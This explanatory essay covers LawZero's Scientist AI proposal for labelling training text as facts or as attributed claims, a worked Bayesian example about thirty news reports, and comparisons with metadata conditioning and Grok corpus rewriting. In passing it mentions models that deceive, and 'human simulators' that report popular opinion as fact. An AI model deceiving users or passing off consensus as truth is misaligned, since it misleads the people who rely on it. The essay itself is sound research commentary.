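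### Recording who said what

In an ordinary corpus, a newspaper's claim about spinach looks much like a measurement or a theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the difference visible in the training data. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the research at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and calls the planned system Scientist AI. It is mainly meant to predict harm without having goals of its own, so that it can check what other AI systems do. But the way it treats text is also relevant to detecting false claims that many sources repeat.

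Before training, a program would turn every text into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source made a statement at a particular place and time. For example, a communication act could record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true, although the claim is false. The program would also record scientific theories as communication acts, so the model could doubt the current consensus.

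The factual form is also used to state hypotheses. No record settles whether the Earth is accelerating upward, so the model has to estimate how likely this is. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable. Whenever a source claims X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain the claim. A component called the Explainer can add others, such as that the writer was joking. The main model, the Predictor, estimates how probable each explanation is, and training rewards it for accounting for the records as a whole. The target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give based on all the records and a broad prior that favours simple theories.

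In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even if many people claimed the Earth was flat, the system could find a better explanation for their claims, which is that they form a group that shares a false belief. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories anyway. Bengio agreed, and said the stronger evidence concerns things that most people get wrong, such as the biases behind discrimination.

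### Thirty reports of a closed factory

Suppose thirty news sites report that a factory has closed. Before reading them, the model assigns a 5% probability to the closure, a 90% probability to the sites all copying one news agency, and a 10% probability to each site checking for itself. Whoever checks has an 80% chance of reporting a closure if the factory has closed, and a 2% chance if it is still open.

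This leaves four explanations to compare. The weight of each is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing all thirty reports if it were correct. For a closed factory and a correct agency report, the weight is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036. The third column shows each explanation's probability, which is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights.

| Explanation | Weight | After the reports | After a meter reading |
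|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, and each site checked | 0.000006 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Closed, and the agency was right | 0.036 | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| Open, and the agency was wrong | 0.0171 | 32.2% | 89.5% |
| Open, and thirty sites made the same mistake | almost 0 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The reports raise the probability of a closure from 5% to 68%. The last column adds one factual observation, that the factory's electricity meter showed normal use the following week. If the chance of such a reading is 5% for a closed factory and 90% for an open one, the probability of a closure falls to about 10%. An ordinary language model trained on the thirty articles would mainly learn to write that the factory had closed.

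The example works only because the model's explanations included copying. Bengio and colleagues require "X is true" to be among the explanations, but the explanation that the sources share an origin has to come from the Explainer. Without it, only the first and last rows would remain, the closure would be practically certain, and the meter reading would make no noticeable difference.

The records should make copying easier to notice because they include dates, and a copy can't be older than its original. Shared misprints would help too, as they do in the copy-detection methods of Dong and colleagues. But a newspaper that rewrote an agency story in its own words, without crediting the agency, would leave few such clues.

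### What the designers assume

LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. One of the two that matter most for shared errors is that facts about the world usually explain what people say better than other statements do. If a chemical has some property, that one fact can explain lab reports, textbooks and warnings in several languages. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what each said can both be true.

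That argument is strongest where most people are right. When a falsehood is popular, facts about people, such as what they read and whom they copied, explain the testimony. The Predictor would have to identify these facts and distinguish them from the claim.

The second assumption is that a statement in factual form will mean what it appears to mean, even on subjects where the corpus has hardly any factual observations. Bengio and colleagues argue informally for both assumptions and recommend testing them in any system someone builds.

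Their claims about accuracy also concern the limit, where the Predictor has enough data and computing power. Even the ideal probability can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or none of the theories under consideration is right. They use "honest" to mean that the Predictor reports its best estimate without regard to the consequences, so an honest answer can be mistaken.

The case for changing the training data is fairly strong for some errors that the records can refute. If the records logically rule out a claim, its ideal probability is zero, and a Predictor with enough data and computing power should approach that value. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that deduction can't settle most statements. When no record contradicts an error, as with the baker who never existed, better records can't supply the missing evidence.

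### Which records count as facts

Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion step must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. This step is important because their framework assumes that every factual observation is true.

Spinach is an example of how a real measurement could become a false fact. Someone who copied the 1908 table of dried foods without its warning would write that 100 g of spinach contains 40 mg of iron. If the program filed that sentence as a direct measurement, the ideal Predictor would have to treat it as certain. No number of corrections filed as testimony could then make it less certain, because Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of 1. Recording that an analyst reported 40 mg would be safer, but that is testimony, so a stricter rule for what counts as a fact would leave fewer facts.

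The researchers expect rare mistakes in conversion and recommend checks on data quality. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations might need their own form, since data can be noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. He also said that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. That is plausible for random errors, which other records will tend to contradict, but less so for an error that appears in every copy of a standard table.

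LawZero's examples of facts are also looser than the paper's definition. The paper uses "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both statements are true, but they are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements and now agree on, not single measurements, computations or proofs.

Wiblin also suggested that an early version could include things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan", but he was responding to a longer outline of a quick prototype and may not have meant to endorse that detail. Relying on agreement would be a serious mistake for detecting shared errors, because it would classify the most widely accepted falsehoods as facts.

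### Would "true" come to mean "widely accepted"?

The Predictor would have to learn what people say as well as what is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good one would retain everything it needs to predict the next word of a text, as a language model does. It could therefore estimate both the probability that spinach is unusually rich in iron and the probability that a newspaper would say so. The risk is that it might give the second probability when a question is phrased as one about fact. A model that answers this way is called a human simulator in the work on eliciting latent knowledge.

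They reply that the factual form has to fit much more than newspapers. The same words appear in measurements, translations, deductions and contradictions, and a variable with a different meaning would explain these less well and take longer to describe. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since a network might also contain beliefs that it can't express in language.

How well the reply works depends on the factual observations, and many subjects will have almost none. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system couldn't learn without any verified facts. They mainly teach it what the factual form means, so that people can later use that form to ask about politics or psychology. Computer programs would be the most important source, because running a program establishes what it outputs. If the system's understanding of the factual form didn't carry over to other subjects, he would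 expect cautious answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

The system could also fail by confidently repeating conventional opinion. When a program prints 17, an informed person will also say that it prints 17, so millions of such facts can't teach the system to tell truth from informed opinion. Proofs that contradicted expert opinion would be more useful. Suppose the corpus labeled the computer-checked refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis as a fact, and labeled older papers as communication acts when they treated 3SUM as hard. A Predictor that confused truth with expert opinion would fit those records badly. But such cases are rare, and they come from mathematics, which is far removed from claims like the one about spinach.

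In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called the conversion step a "truthification pipeline". He couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables would drift, and suggested checking them against a normal language model's answers. That might catch a statement whose meaning had become bizarre, but it probably wouldn't catch one that had come to mean "most people accept this", because the normal model may give the same answer.

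The paper suggests a better test, asking about the same claim in both forms. As with truth probes, the test would have to include popular falsehoods, such as the spinach claim in a 1910 corpus, for which the two probabilities should differ.

### No results from a trained system

The 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor, and in late November 2026 LawZero's list of its research included no paper on one. Earlier that month, researchers were still building the system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The project does have resources. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the project's core components, and in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero.

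Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. The other would take an existing language model and continue training it on the converted records. LawZero had already found that most open models scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their makers had tuned them to those tests. That makes it hard to tell whether the method in the second experiment reduces a model's ability.

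Continued training would take less compute but lose the mathematical guarantees. It would also be a weaker test for shared errors, because the model would already have learned the popular claims as ordinary text. Both experiments are also designed mainly to measure deception. A model could stop deceiving people and still repeat popular errors it had learned as true, such as the claim that spinach is unusually rich in iron.

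### Training with simpler source labels

Other researchers have added source labels to training text without changing the training objective. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of its text, then drops the addresses near the end of training so the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster and improved performance on a range of tasks. Putting a suitable label in the prompt improved performance further and reduced harmful outputs. The researchers don't know how the labels help.

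These results show that models became more capable and better at prediction, but not that they became better at judging popular falsehoods. In the earlier example of a hundred passages about spinach, labels could help a model predict which ninety call it a good source of iron and which ten call it a poor one. The model would still have no reason to decide which group was right.

A user could prompt such a model with the web address of a dietetics journal and get the better answer. But then the user has decided which source to trust, so the model hasn't detected the false claim on its own.

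The experiment on implicit meta-learning by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to testing trust, because the tags on statements affected which ones the model later used to answer questions, not just how well it predicted labelled text. But the tags showed whether a statement agreed with the training answers, not whether it was true.

Labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained with and without labels on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden rules behind each text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden context from a short prompt, although they caught up when the prompt was longer. This suggests that a model trained with source labels may be worse at inferring where a text comes from, though the experiment didn't involve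 true and false claims. Readers often have to make that kind of inference, because the signs that texts share an origin can be small clues in the texts themselves.

More recent studies mostly put information about sources in the prompt, not in the training data. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reviews several of them, including Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that attributes altered answers to real news outlets. It distinguishes misjudging an outlet's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgement. It also notes that any overall rating is limited because a source's credibility depends on the claim. Shared errors are an extreme case, since they are claims that otherwise reliable sources get wrong.

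None of these experiments tested the distinctive part of LawZero's proposal, the separate estimate of whether each claim is true. To isolate its effect, researchers could use the corpus of invented bridges described earlier and classify the toll accounts as factual observations. They would train one model on plain text, one on text with source labels, and one with LawZero's full method. If the third did no better than the second on bridges whose most commonly stated opening year was false, the separate estimate would not have helped on those bridges.

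### Letting a model rewrite its own corpus

Elon Musk proposed a more drastic change in June 2025. He wrote on X that his company xAI would use its next Grok model to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. His plan would remove the false claims that LawZero would keep with a record of who made them.

However, the model that decides what to delete was trained on text containing the errors. Suppose it has accepted the popular view of spinach and rewrites the same hundred passages. It will leave alone the ninety that repeat this view and "correct" the ten that dispute it. The next model will then train on a hundred passages that repeat the error and none that correct it. The training penalty for predicting "good" or "poor" will also fall to zero, so the rewritten corpus will look like an improvement by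 that measure.

Using one model to rewrite the next model's training data helps when the first model judges claims correctly. If it judges 900 of 1,000 disputed claims correctly, rewriting would remove the false version of those 900 and the true version of the other 100. The next model would probably be more consistent on all 1,000, but its makers would have lost the evidence they needed to find the 100 mistakes.

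Rewriting would also remove clues about copying. A model that corrected "the chemist Bingo" would erase a misprint that could show two newspapers had a common source. It would also give all the passages a new shared origin, because one model would have edited them.

A model can do more than recall what it learned. It can also calculate, run programs and compare passages that no writer ever compared. Semnani and colleagues' system found real contradictions in Wikipedia this way, although people had to confirm them. A rewriting model that worked like this could correct some refutable errors. This would be safer if it attached each correction and the reasons for it to the original text, so that a later model could reject the correction.

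The closest public counterpart to Musk's plan is Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Grok produces the articles, some of them adapted from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the sources that the two encyclopaedias cite, using ratings by Wikipedia's editors. Sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7% on Grokipedia, while those rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% and 5.4%. About 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations were to blacklisted sources, but 5.5% of its articles had at least one, nine times the proportion on Wikipedia.

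Those figures describe the articles' citations, not their accuracy. Someone who thinks Wikipedia's editors are biased could also reject their ratings of sources, although the researchers also found low-quality sources using broader outside ratings. Still, if Grok had been good at removing errors, it probably would not have relied more on sources with a poor record. The comparison can't show what a model would learn from Grokipedia. To find that out, researchers would have to train a model on it and test that model on claims whose truth they had established separately.

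LawZero's conversion step would carry a similar risk if a language model did the sorting. The model might label the popular claim about spinach as a fact, and the Predictor would then have to accept it. But Bunge's footnote would still be in the corpus under his name, so researchers who found the mistake could relabel the claim as testimony and train again.
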